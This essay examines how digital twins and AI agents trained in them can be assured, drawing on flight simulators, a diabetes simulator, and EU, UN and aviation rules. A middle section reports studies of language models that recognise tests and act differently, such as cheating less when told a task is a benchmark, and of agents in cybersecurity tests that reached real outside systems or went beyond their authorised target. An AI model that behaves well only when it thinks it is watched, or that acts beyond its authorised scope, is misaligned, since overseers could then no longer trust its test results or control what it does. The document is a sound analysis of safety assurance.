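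The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2014) proposed standards for simulators used to train pilots outside the normal range of flight and in bad weather. Simulators would still be approved separately, but the approval would extend to the tasks that had caused concern. A twin's certificate could likewise list the uses it covers, though an agent may do things that nobody anticipated when writing the list.

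### Virtual patients with diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas measures their glucose with a sensor, calculates an insulin dose with a controller and delivers it with a pump. Each dose changes later readings, so the system is a closed loop. The universities of Virginia and Padova built the UVA/Padova simulator to test these systems. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* divides the simulation into a virtual patient, a sensor, a pump and the controller under test.

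A virtual patient is a set of equations for how meals and insulin affect glucose, with numbers that differ from one patient to another. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* explains that the developers treated these numbers as a joint distribution. In symbols, patient i has a list of parameters

θᵢ = (θᵢ₁, θᵢ₂, …, θᵢₙ), drawn from p(θ).

Sampling the parameters together preserves the relationships between them. For example, if patients who absorb food quickly also tend to respond differently to insulin, a suitable joint distribution would keep that pattern, whereas sampling each parameter separately would lose it. The original population had 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The developers also simulated sensor and pump errors, so that controllers had to work with imperfect readings and doses.

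According to *Diabetes Technology*, users can connect any glucose sensor, pump and control algorithm to the virtual patients. The simulator runs a day in less than two seconds, so simulating one patient for a year takes about 12 minutes. Like the London twin, it was therefore meant to be used with many controllers.

#### What the FDA accepted

According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the FDA accepted the simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical study of closed-loop insulin control. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes the acceptance as covering certain insulin treatments, such as the artificial pancreas, modified forms of insulin and glucose sensors. The FDA did not accept the simulator as a substitute for clinical trials in people.

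This limited the effect of a false result, since a controller that passed only because of a flaw in the simulator would still face a human trial before doctors could rely on it. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good performance in the simulator does not guarantee good performance in people. The simulator is useful for ruling out poor treatments, checking whether the algorithm is stable and testing extreme situations that would be dangerous for a patient.

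Each controller still had to be tested in the simulator after the FDA accepted it. Software engineers usually test individual functions and the interfaces between them. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* argues that these tests cannot show whether an algorithm is safe and effective once it interacts with a patient's metabolism. The simulator was therefore assured separately, and each controller was then tested together with virtual patients and later with real ones.

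#### The missing times of day

According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2008 and 2013 versions of the accepted simulator left out changes in insulin sensitivity during the day and the dawn phenomenon, a rise in glucose in the early morning. A virtual patient who ate the same meal at breakfast, lunch and dinner would therefore have the same glucose response each time.

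Suppose a real patient needs 20% more insulin for a given breakfast than for the same food at dinner. In the early simulator, a controller that gave equal doses at both meals could look perfect. Nothing in the simulator would train a learning algorithm to vary the dose by time of day. Adding more virtual patients would not help if all of them lacked the daily pattern.

A 2017 version added these daily changes, more models of how the body absorbs insulin, and a model of sensor error. Its simulated glucose levels over the day closely matched readings from real patients. Nine years after the original acceptance, the developers had extended the simulator's operational domain from single meals to whole days.

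Some researchers continued to use versions without the daily changes. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used version 3.2 and acknowledged that omitting these changes could limit the significance of simulations with several meals. Others use an open-source copy written in Python. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* chose it because the proprietary version requires algorithms to run inside a particular commercial program. The FDA's acceptance of the original in 2008 does not show that such a copy is accurate, though it may be. Researchers who cite the approval also need to show that their version behaves like the one the FDA accepted.

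#### From virtual patients to people

Human trials of a learned controller can start with a few people. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reviews a pilot trial of AIDANET, an insulin system controlled by a small neural network. Six adults with type 1 diabetes spent one week on their usual commercial systems and one week on AIDANET, in random order, while living normally. Their average glucose was 168.0 milligrams per decilitre with usual care and 161.3 with AIDANET. When they used AIDANET without announcing meals, they spent 67.7% of the time in the target range and 1.6% below it, where low glucose can become dangerous.

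These results are encouraging, but a one-week test with six people could easily miss a rare failure. They also give little evidence about controllers that learn by trial and reward, because AIDANET's network closely reproduces the doses of an earlier algorithm. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of its small automatic doses differed from that algorithm's by less than 0.032 units of insulin. A network that copies existing doses this closely has little room to develop new behavior that exploits a simulator.

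Trials in people can also show how often a learned component makes mistakes in ordinary use. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that detects meals and recommends an insulin dose. In a randomised trial, it detected 83.3% of unannounced meals, after an average of 25.9 minutes. But 16.6% of its detections were false alarms, each of which could prompt an unnecessary dose. On one measure of the rise in glucose after meals, the system did not differ significantly from a conventional algorithm.

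The evidence is weaker for controllers trained by reinforcement learning in versions of the UVA/Padova simulator. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* combines reinforcement learning with a conventional algorithm and a limit on unsafe doses. The paper reports tests on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children in the open-source copy of the simulator, and describes simulation as a necessary step before research in people. The safety limit may prevent some dangerous doses whatever the controller has learned. But success on virtual patients cannot show whether the controller relies on differences between those patients and real ones.

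### How a trained agent differs from a trainee

Pilots and conventional insulin controllers had protections that do not automatically apply to an agent trained and tested in one twin:

| Protection | Pilots | Conventional insulin controllers | Agent trained and tested in one twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited use of the simulator | Training for a particular aircraft type | In place of animal trials | Possibly any agent and any scenario |
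| Skill from another source | Real flying and instruction | Equations chosen by engineers | Little or none if the agent learns only in the twin |
| A test outside the simulator | Real flights with colleagues | Trials in people | None until somebody arranges one |

The builders of the London twin could restore the first protection by limiting its certificate to particular instructions and traffic conditions. In the Flight 587 exercise, software overrode a qualified simulator's normal response to the pilot, so the builders would also need to control the scenarios.

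The source of an agent's skill depends on how its developers built it. Hawk's rules came from human experts, so it is like a human trainee in this respect. An agent that learns entirely by trial and reward in the twin has no other experience to contradict what it learns there. It can also repeat a situation millions of times, whereas the first officer of Flight 587 took his simulator training only four times.

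A human trainee can also ask why a simulated aircraft is not responding to the controls, or recognise that an instructor has set up an artificial situation. An agent that receives only observations and rewards usually cannot report that something seems wrong. Its developers would have to look for the discrepancy themselves, and they have little reason to look while the agent's score is rising.

The independent trial is the hardest protection to restore. The AIDANET trial began with six adults for one week, but an equally small trial in airspace could still put hundreds of passengers on a single aircraft at risk. A shadow trial avoids this risk only because nobody carries out the agent's instructions. The instructors who graded Hawk and Falcon saw only simulated traffic.

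## What if the agent can tell that it is in a simulation?

A test in a digital twin shows how an agent will behave in deployment only if the agent behaves the same way in both. AI agents built on large language models can often recognise a test, and some of them behave differently when they do. The effect varies between agents, and even between consecutive versions of the same agent, so nobody can measure it by examining the twin alone. The studies cited below tested chatbots and software agents, and none of them used an industrial digital twin.

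### Different inputs and recognised tests

A rules-based agent such as Hawk cannot represent the fact that it is in a test. It would issue the same instructions in the twin and in a real sector if it received the same inputs, but its behaviour can still differ because the inputs differ. Suppose one of its rules applies when two aircraft are at the same level. The twin might report both at exactly 35,000 feet, while a real radar feed reports one of them 100 feet lower, so the rule would apply in the twin but not in the real sector.

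A narrow learned controller, such as a neural network that receives only positions, speeds and levels, has the same weakness, for example when a radar report is missing. It may also exploit a flaw in the simulator, as the robots that slid along walls did, without any representation of being tested. Engineers can look for these failures by adding realistic errors to the inputs and checking how the controller's instructions change.

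A large language model learns from text that includes descriptions of how people test AI. An agent built on one can combine small clues to infer that it is in a test, then act on that inference. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, a term that does not imply consciousness. In the London twin, such an agent might notice that the traffic dates from July 2019, that an hour of traffic passes in 72 seconds, or that the sector is called Medway, which published papers describe as a training sector. These clues have no bearing on how to keep aircraft apart, and a network that receives only positions, speeds and levels could not use them. Project Bluebird's published trials did not face this problem, because neither Hawk nor Falcon directs traffic with a language model.

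The twin and the agent both affect how easy the test is to recognise. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a session comes from the twin or from real operations, and the two are equally likely. Let δ be the total variation distance between what it observes in the two settings, the same measure that the simulation lemma uses. The best possible agent guesses correctly with probability

(1 + δ)/2.

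If one clue appears in 60% of twin sessions and 10% of real ones, and nothing else differs, then δ is 0.5 and the best possible agent correctly identifies which setting it is in 75% of the time. An agent that overlooks the clue is right half the time. The twin therefore limits how accurate any agent can be, but how close an agent gets to that limit depends on its ability to spot and use the clue.

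### How often models recognise a test

In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that leading models recognise evaluations more often than they would by chance, according to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026). *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a similar result for models asked to classify transcripts as tests or real use. Neo Research also found the ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

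An agent may recognise a simulation from its training data. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses a classification by Needham and colleagues that includes cases where a model recalls a well-known test in this way. This could matter for the London twin because Pepper and colleagues planned to publish an open-source version. A language model trained after the release might have seen the twin's code and documentation.

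An agent that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the question unprompted. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines when agents do. It revisits an experimental training run for OpenAI's o3 model that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, described in September 2025. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities, before any safety training, and included no alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Even so, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model's written reasoning identified such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during the run. The share on difficult engineering tests stayed at zero.

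This suggests that developers can produce evaluation awareness without intending to. An agent trained only to direct traffic efficiently might also become better at recognising a safety test. Incentives also mattered. In one environment, this kind of reasoning increased during training when researchers told the model that a high score would block its deployment, but not when they said a low score would block it.

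Newer models show more of it. Developers publish test results for each new model in a document called a system card, and the cards from late 2026 all report substantial awareness:

- Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast, a trade publication.
- OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.
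- Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

The percentages from the two companies are not comparable. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and they counted a transcript only if those readings linked awareness of a test to a particular choice by the model. cheema complains that the card gives almost no information about whether such choices improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much.

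Counts based on written reasoning may also be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing this down. The newsletter Transformer makes this point about GPT-6 Astra, which puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did. In the o3 study, one test tempts the model to falsify records. The share of samples with written reasoning about grading or monitoring fell from 54.9% late in the capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had learned to leave the reasoning unwritten.

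### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

An agent can recognise every test and still behave exactly as it would in deployment. Let q be the share of sessions that an agent treats as tests. Let u₁ be its rate of unsafe instructions when it believes it is in a test, and u₀ its rate when it does not. If nothing else differs between the twin and reality, then

real unsafe rate − twin unsafe rate = (q_twin − q_real) · (u₀ − u₁).

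Suppose an agent believes it is being tested in 80% of twin sessions and 10% of real ones. Suppose also that it gives unsafe instructions in 1% of cases when it believes this and 5% when it does not. It will then give unsafe instructions in 1.8% of cases in the twin and 4.6% in reality. If the agent behaved the same way under both beliefs, the two rates would be equal, however often it recognised the twin.

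Estimates of u₀ − u₁ vary widely. The clearest recent example of a large effect comes from peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, which compares two consecutive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The experiment used a programming environment that offers an obvious chance to cheat, and added one line to the prompt to say that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

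| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The work took only a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. It covers a single environment, and telling a model that it is in a test isn't the same as letting it find out. But if the result holds, an assessor who had tested this environment with Fable 5.1 would have concluded that recognition hardly mattered, which would have been wrong for the next version.

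Anthropic has also changed a model's internal activity directly. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes one of the company's system cards, which reports that suppressing one internal representation of being in a test moderately increased misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend. Changing other representations, or making random changes as a control, had much smaller effects.

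Several studies found that awareness of being tested had little or no effect on models' behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that when Knecht and colleagues added or removed statements about being in a test from the reasoning of openly available models, the models' answers changed slightly at most. The same paper notes, however, that a similar intervention by Schoen and colleagues did change how often models acted covertly. During the o3 training run, the model reasoned more about oversight in a test that asks it to report its own answers to a safety board, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it had started.

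The effect can depend on the subject of the test as well as on the model. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues with ten language models and 32 values, such as sympathy and autonomy. In everyday dilemmas, each model could follow a rule or act on the value that the rule told it to set aside. The models followed the rule more often when a cue suggested that someone might monitor their answers. Averaged over the values, the difference ranged from about 5 percentage points for one model to 50 for another. About a quarter of the variation depended on the combination of model and value, although the researchers could not fully separate the effect of the value from that of the rule's wording.

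#### When a test makes an agent look worse

An agent can behave worse in a test than in deployment, though people usually worry about the reverse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six OpenAI models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

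What the models thought the test was measuring seems to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because some treated a genuine warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Stating that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right objective raised the success rate substantially and naming a wrong one lowered it. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, so part of the original gap may have other causes, though the experiment with stated objectives doesn't have this weakness.

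The same could happen in an airspace exercise. Suppose a simulated pilot reports severe turbulence and asks to descend at once. The agent might refuse because it thinks it is being tested on whether it resists unauthorised requests. An assessor would then record a dangerous failure that might never occur with real pilots. The agent might also pass an exercise by guessing what the instructor wanted to see. In both cases, the grade would partly depend on how well the agent guessed the purpose of the exercise.

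### Why one certificate cannot cover every agent

A twin's builders could remove the clues they know about, for example by changing dates and sector names. But to certify that no agent could recognise the twin, they would need its outputs to be almost indistinguishable from real data, which is nearly as demanding as the simulation lemma's requirement. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem in the company's own tests. According to Infobae's summary, a test environment that was realistic enough for one generation of models may be recognisably artificial to the next. A twin could therefore become easier to recognise even if it did not change.

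Building the environment from real records only partly helps to keep an agent from recognising the simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the closest equivalent to a twin in this research. The method starts with de-identified conversations from a recent deployment and simulates how a new model would behave in them. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the simulated replies from software tools can still reveal the simulation. The London twin also mixes recorded and simulated behaviour, and an agent might notice that the neighbouring controllers never react.

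The strongest reply to this argument is that developers could make the agent behave the same way whether or not it believes it is in a simulation. Anthropic asks for this in its published principles for Claude, and cheema calls the property evaluation invariance. If an agent had it, it would no longer matter whether the agent could recognise the twin. But a developer has to demonstrate invariance for each agent, either by comparing its behaviour in tests and in real use or by changing its belief about which of the two it is in. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. An assessor would need access to the agent's internals to do something similar.

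Without such evidence, a good result may mean little. Transformer reports that Apollo Research concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way, given the model's awareness of evaluations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator of another model declined to issue an assessment for a similar reason. A shadow trial would provide more realistic inputs than a twin, but the agent could still notice that the aircraft do not follow its instructions.

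### When a test reaches real systems

Assessors can also make the opposite error and treat an environment as closed when it is connected to the outside world. In 2026 several developers disclosed that agents in misconfigured cybersecurity tests had acted on real outside systems. Ward's commentary *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (2026) counts at least three laboratories and notes that the companies affected had never agreed to take part. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test based partly on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised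 target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. These results are useful evidence about the agents, but they can't show whether another test environment is closed, because that depends on how engineers have connected it. Even an agent that follows its instructions could affect a real system through a wrongly connected simulation. Twins need particular care because, under the UK government's definition, data must be able to flow both ways between a twin and its physical counterpart. Before an agent trains in such a twin, somebody has to show that the agent's commands cannot reach real aircraft.

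## What do regulators and standards require today?

Regulators mostly assess a simulation for a stated purpose and assess the AI agent separately. The European Union has detailed rules on using simulation to test self-driving vehicles, but it also requires physical tests. Aviation authorities are still writing their rules for AI, and the main European proposal does not yet cover agents trained by reinforcement learning.

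### Context of use

Under the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard V&V 40 (2018), engineers who rely on simulation to develop medical devices begin by stating the model's context of use, meaning its role and scope in answering a particular question. The model's credibility applies only to that question. A simulation of blood flow might be good enough to choose between two designs for an artificial heart valve, but not to predict how long either will last.

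How much evidence the developer needs depends on the risk of relying on the model. This risk depends on how much the model influences the decision compared with other evidence, and how serious a wrong decision would be. The risk would be low if researchers used the London twin only to choose which of two agents to develop further. It would be very high if results from the twin were the only evidence gathered before an agent directed real aircraft.

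The FDA recommends a similar process in its 2023 guidance on simulations that companies submit for medical devices. In 2025 it proposed applying the same idea to AI models that support decisions about drugs. The agency's 2008 acceptance of the diabetes simulator was similarly narrow, covering preclinical tests but not trials in people.

Other general frameworks tie credibility to a purpose. NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. It requires analysts to tell decision-makers how credible a particular set of results is. The US National Academies' 2024 report on digital twins ties validation to the twin's purpose. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, has one recommended practice for digital twins and another for AI-enabled systems. A company that trains an agent in a twin would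 have to work out how to use the two together.

#### Should the context name the agent?

Keane and colleagues define the London twin's intended use as estimating what would happen under different courses of action, in order to train and test multiple AI agents. This definition doesn't name any agent, but it is specific enough for a question such as how long a Boeing 737 takes to descend without further instructions. It is too general for asking whether the August 2025 version of Hawk would keep aircraft apart in the London Middle sector, because the answer depends on how well the twin simulates the situations Hawk creates.

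V&V 40 addresses this under "applicability", which requires the developer to show that the validation tests are relevant to the context of use. Tests on flights directed by human controllers would still count as evidence for Hawk, but the developer would have to explain why they are relevant to Hawk's instructions.

The context should include the agent's version number whenever results from the twin count towards the agent's approval. An assessor can learn little about an agent's behaviour from its name, since developers can retrain the agent without renaming it. The context could instead describe a family of agents, as a certificate based on value equivalence would, but an assessor can't easily confirm that a learned agent belongs to the family.

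### Road vehicles in the European Union

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 governs the type-approval of automated driving systems, the process in which a public authority certifies a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online collection of laws, allows simulated tests as evidence if the manufacturer demonstrates that its virtual toolchain (the linked programs that run the simulation) is credible. The manufacturer has to cover five areas:

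1. Management: it documents each release, keeps every version that produced certification data, and can trace any result to its version.
2. The team: it documents the training of the people who validate the simulation and the people who use it.
3. Description: it states the aim of the tests, the simulation's assumptions and limits, and why the remaining difference from reality is acceptable.
4. Data: it shows that the data used for validation cover the functions it wants to simulate.
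5. Verification, validation and uncertainty: it looks for errors in the code and the calculations, finds the inputs that affect the results most, compares simulated results with real ones, and estimates how far the results could be off.

The last estimate determines the safety margin. Suppose a simulated car stops 3 metres short of a pedestrian, and the uncertainties in tyre grip, braking and sensor delay add up to 2 metres either way. The real car should still stop at least 1 metre short. If the uncertainty were 4 metres, the simulation could not show that the car would miss the pedestrian.

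As in V&V 40, how much assessment a model needs depends on the consequences for human safety and on how much the simulated results influence the driving system, so not every model needs the full assessment. The authority reviews the manufacturer's documents and may also carry out physical tests to check the complete toolchain. However, it may not substitute its own judgement of the team's expertise for the manufacturer's.

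#### Is the simulation tied to one vehicle?

The assessment ends by defining the limits within which the manufacturer may use the simulation as evidence. These limits depend on the operational domain and the purpose of the tests, and are tied less closely to a particular driving system. The final type-approval certificate identifies the vehicle type and the driving software, but a manufacturer may carry over results from earlier credibility assessments, even if the software was different. A manufacturer could therefore reuse much of the evidence for a toolchain validated for one car when it seeks approval for the next, as long as it showed that the toolchain suited the new tests. This allows a limited form of separate assurance for the simulation within the approval of a particular vehicle.

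The credibility rules contain little about how the driving software might affect the simulation's accuracy. The manufacturer can validate models of the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings separately or in combination, but none of the listed options includes the driving software's decisions. The regulation defines both closed-loop tests and tests against recorded traffic, but does not state when a closed loop is necessary. It also requires enough validation scenarios to show that the toolchain "will perform in the same manner" in other scenarios. A finite set of comparisons cannot prove this, because the driving software may create situations that none of the comparisons covered.

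The physical tests partly make up for these gaps. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of them wherever they are relevant to the vehicle's operational domain. In one, the vehicle must keep its lane for at least five minutes, and in others, a dummy pedestrian crosses its path at 5 km/h and a dummy cyclist at 15 km/h. If the software had learned in simulation to expect cyclists to always brake for it, a dummy that keeps moving at a steady speed would expose this. The tests might still miss a learned behavior that causes trouble only when several drivers in a row refuse to give way.

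After approval, manufacturers must report safety-critical events without delay and send the authority an annual report showing that the vehicle's performance on the road is consistent with what the manufacturer and authority found before it went on sale. These reports could reveal that the simulation was too optimistic, but only after the public had been exposed to the risk.

The regulation is in force, but a small-series scheme limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* adds requirements for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h, as a step towards lifting the registration limit for that use. It does not change the credibility rules for simulation.

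### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted identical rules for automated driving under two international agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains how the agreements differ. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a vehicle made in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not include this mutual recognition.

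The version under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object, so the regulation cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, which would take 13 objections if there are still 62 parties.

Manufacturers will have to show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). They must also show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft under the 1998 agreement relies on audited safety management instead of explicit performance limits. Manufacturers have to combine simulation with track and road tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal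 also requires them to write a safety case for the whole driving task.

A safety case of this kind would be a natural place to discuss whether the driving software relies on errors in the simulation. Mutual recognition makes this more important, because if one authority accepts a weak argument about a simulation, vehicles approved on that basis can be sold in dozens of countries.

### Aviation

EASA published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with them as a team, but not Level 3, which is advanced automation with partial supervision or none. Keane and colleagues place their agents between Levels 2 and 3, because the agents can select and carry out actions while a human retains some power to override them. They consider the twin arguably Level 1, since it only informs decisions by predicting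 trajectories. The twin and an agent therefore fall into different categories, and the guidance may not cover some of the agents' abilities.

Software engineers traditionally follow a V-shaped process, in which they write requirements at increasing levels of detail and then test the finished software against each level. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. Developers justify their data and choice of model, keep separate data for training and testing, and check the trained model. They then check it again in the form that will run. Keane and colleagues follow this process for the twin's descent model.

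If developers followed the W-shaped process for an agent trained in the twin, the simulated traffic would be the agent's training data. EASA expects such data to be complete, representative and free of uncorrected errors, so the developers would presumably have to show that the twin's traffic meets this standard. The twin's fidelity would then become part of the evidence for the agent. But checking existing data would not cover the new data that the agent's own instructions generate during training.

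#### What the 2025 proposal leaves out

EASA turned its guidance into a formal rule proposal in 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of examples. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, and hybrid and generative AI later. It also planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

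One of Project Bluebird's agents uses reinforcement learning, and Hawk's expert rules would probably count as a knowledge-based system, so both would have to wait for later rules. The twin's descent model, which the team fitted to recorded flights, is much closer to what the proposal covers. European rules of this kind could therefore apply to part of the twin before they apply to the agents. That would separate the two in practice, but only because of the order in which EASA is writing its rules.

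The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) regulates air traffic control in the UK, where EASA's rules are not binding. The CAA published its strategy for AI and a response to AI-enabled automation in 2024, and Keane and colleagues expect its guidance to resemble EASA's. The CAA already recommends assurance cases for safety. The top-level claim of an assurance case can be about the twin, the agent or both together, so this recommendation does not settle whether the twin can be assured separately.

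The FAA published a roadmap for assuring AI in 2024. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, began work in 2019 on a joint standard for products that use machine learning. Existing software standards rely on engineers specifying what a program does, but a learned model gets much of its behaviour from data.

#### Learning during operation

Keane and colleagues write that EASA's guidance and the FAA's roadmap both treat real-time learning as incompatible with current certification processes. This is probably because every update changes the system that the authority certified.

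They apply this point to live data in the twin, but not every live update is a form of learning. Suppose the twin predicts an aircraft's position as

y = f(x; θ),

where x contains the latest radar and weather data and θ contains the settings of the model, such as its average drag curves. A new wind forecast changes x but leaves the model as it was. An assessor could certify the model for a stated range of x. If the developers refit the drag curves to last night's flights, they change θ, and the old test results describe a model that is no longer running.

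An agent that plans with the twin's predictions may also give different instructions after such a change, even if its own code and weights stay the same. Its certificate would therefore have to state which version of the twin it uses.

The main regimes treat the simulation and the agent as follows:

| Regime | Simulation | Agent | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| V&V 40 and NASA-STD-7009 | Credibility for a stated question or set of results | Outside their scope | Only if the question names the agent |
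| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Credibility assessment within a vehicle's approval | Review of the driving system and physical tests | No specific check for reliance on the simulation |
| UN rules on automated driving | Credibility criteria for test environments | Audits, safety case and monitoring | Possible within the safety case |
| EASA's guidance and 2025 proposal | Learned parts, such as a descent model | Levels 1 and 2, with reinforcement learning to follow | Unsettled |
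| CAA assurance cases | Possible | Possible | Possible if the top-level claim names both |

### SMART and the 96% figure

The FAA already uses a digital twin of this general kind. Its platform, Strategic Management of Airspace Routes and Trajectories (SMART), predicts demand and weather problems hours, days or weeks ahead and suggests changes to traffic. According to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026), FAA head Bryan Bedford said in May 2026 that three vendors had built twins that represented the airspace at "about a 96% confidence level", but he did not say what the figure measured.

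In statistics, a confidence level means little without its range. It is impressive to be 96% confident that a flight will land within two minutes of the forecast, but not that it will land within two hours. Bedford may have meant accuracy. If so, airlines and controllers would need to know which quantity the vendors predicted, how far ahead, and whether they tested the twins on data not used to build them.

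An average can also hide the conditions that matter most. Suppose storms affect 5% of hours. A twin that is right 99% of the time in ordinary weather and only 39% of the time in storms would still be right 96% of the time overall:

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.39 = 0.96.

Such a twin would be least reliable when the FAA most needed help with delays.

The figure is also for the airspace as it works today. Bedford complained that airlines schedule flights however they like, and he wants to use SMART to adjust their schedules in advance. A twin fitted to current schedules may be less accurate once airlines follow the new ones, and could be wrong about how they would respond. Bedford also gave the figure for three vendors' twins together, not for one named version.

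In September the FAA launched a limited version of SMART, an AI aviation data tool, around Washington, D.C. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that Air Space Intelligence built the platform under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million. FAA staff and local managers are supposed to review every suggestion before anyone acts on it. The agency wants the platform to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety, and controllers still keep aircraft apart.

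This context of use is much less demanding than letting an agent direct aircraft. A bad suggestion would usually waste time and fuel, and a reviewer could reject it. But the reviewer's ability to catch bad suggestions depends on what they know. If SMART recommends holding 20 departures because of a storm, the reviewer can check another weather forecast, but if the reason is that its twin predicts congestion six hours later, the reviewer may have no independent prediction to compare it with.

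## How can a twin and an agent be assured together?

Assessors can assure a twin and an agent together by keeping the two separate assurance cases and adding a smaller third case. The third case covers what happens when this agent runs in this twin, which the other two leave out. Methods exist for most of the third case, and engineers have used some of them on a real aircraft system. Evidence from real traffic is much harder to get, because nobody carries out the agent's instructions in a shadow trial and ruling out rare failures takes hundreds of thousands of hours.

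### Five claims about the pair

The goal claim of a joint case has to name its subject exactly. An example would be "the August 2025 version of Hawk, tested in release 3 of the twin, is safe enough for a limited live trial in the London Middle sector". The twin's case and the agent's case support this claim as modules. The pairing case then adds five claims:

| Claim about the pair | Main evidence |
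|---|---|
| Coverage: the agent's situations and instructions lie where the twin is validated. | Logs of closed-loop tests, compared with the twin's validation data |
| Transfer: the agent's score survives in a second, independently built simulator. | The same scenarios run in both simulators |
| Stability: the closed loop stays safe under delays and errors. | Tests with added faults, and a search for likely failures |
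| Match: the agent behaves the same way in the twin and in reality. | A shadow trial, then limited live trials |
| Change: any update to either part triggers a stated re-check. | Version records and comparisons of old and new versions |

Keane and colleagues describe a way to check training data, suggested in EASA's guidance, by dividing the operational domain into boxes based on the relevant features and confirming that the data fill them well enough. Assessors could measure coverage by counting the agent's instructions in the same boxes. If Hawk gave 200,000 instructions in testing and 1,600 of them fell in boxes with fewer than 100 recorded examples, coverage would be 99.2%. But the other 0.8% may include instructions given at the most dangerous moments, so the developers would have to stop Hawk from giving those instructions or collect evidence about them.

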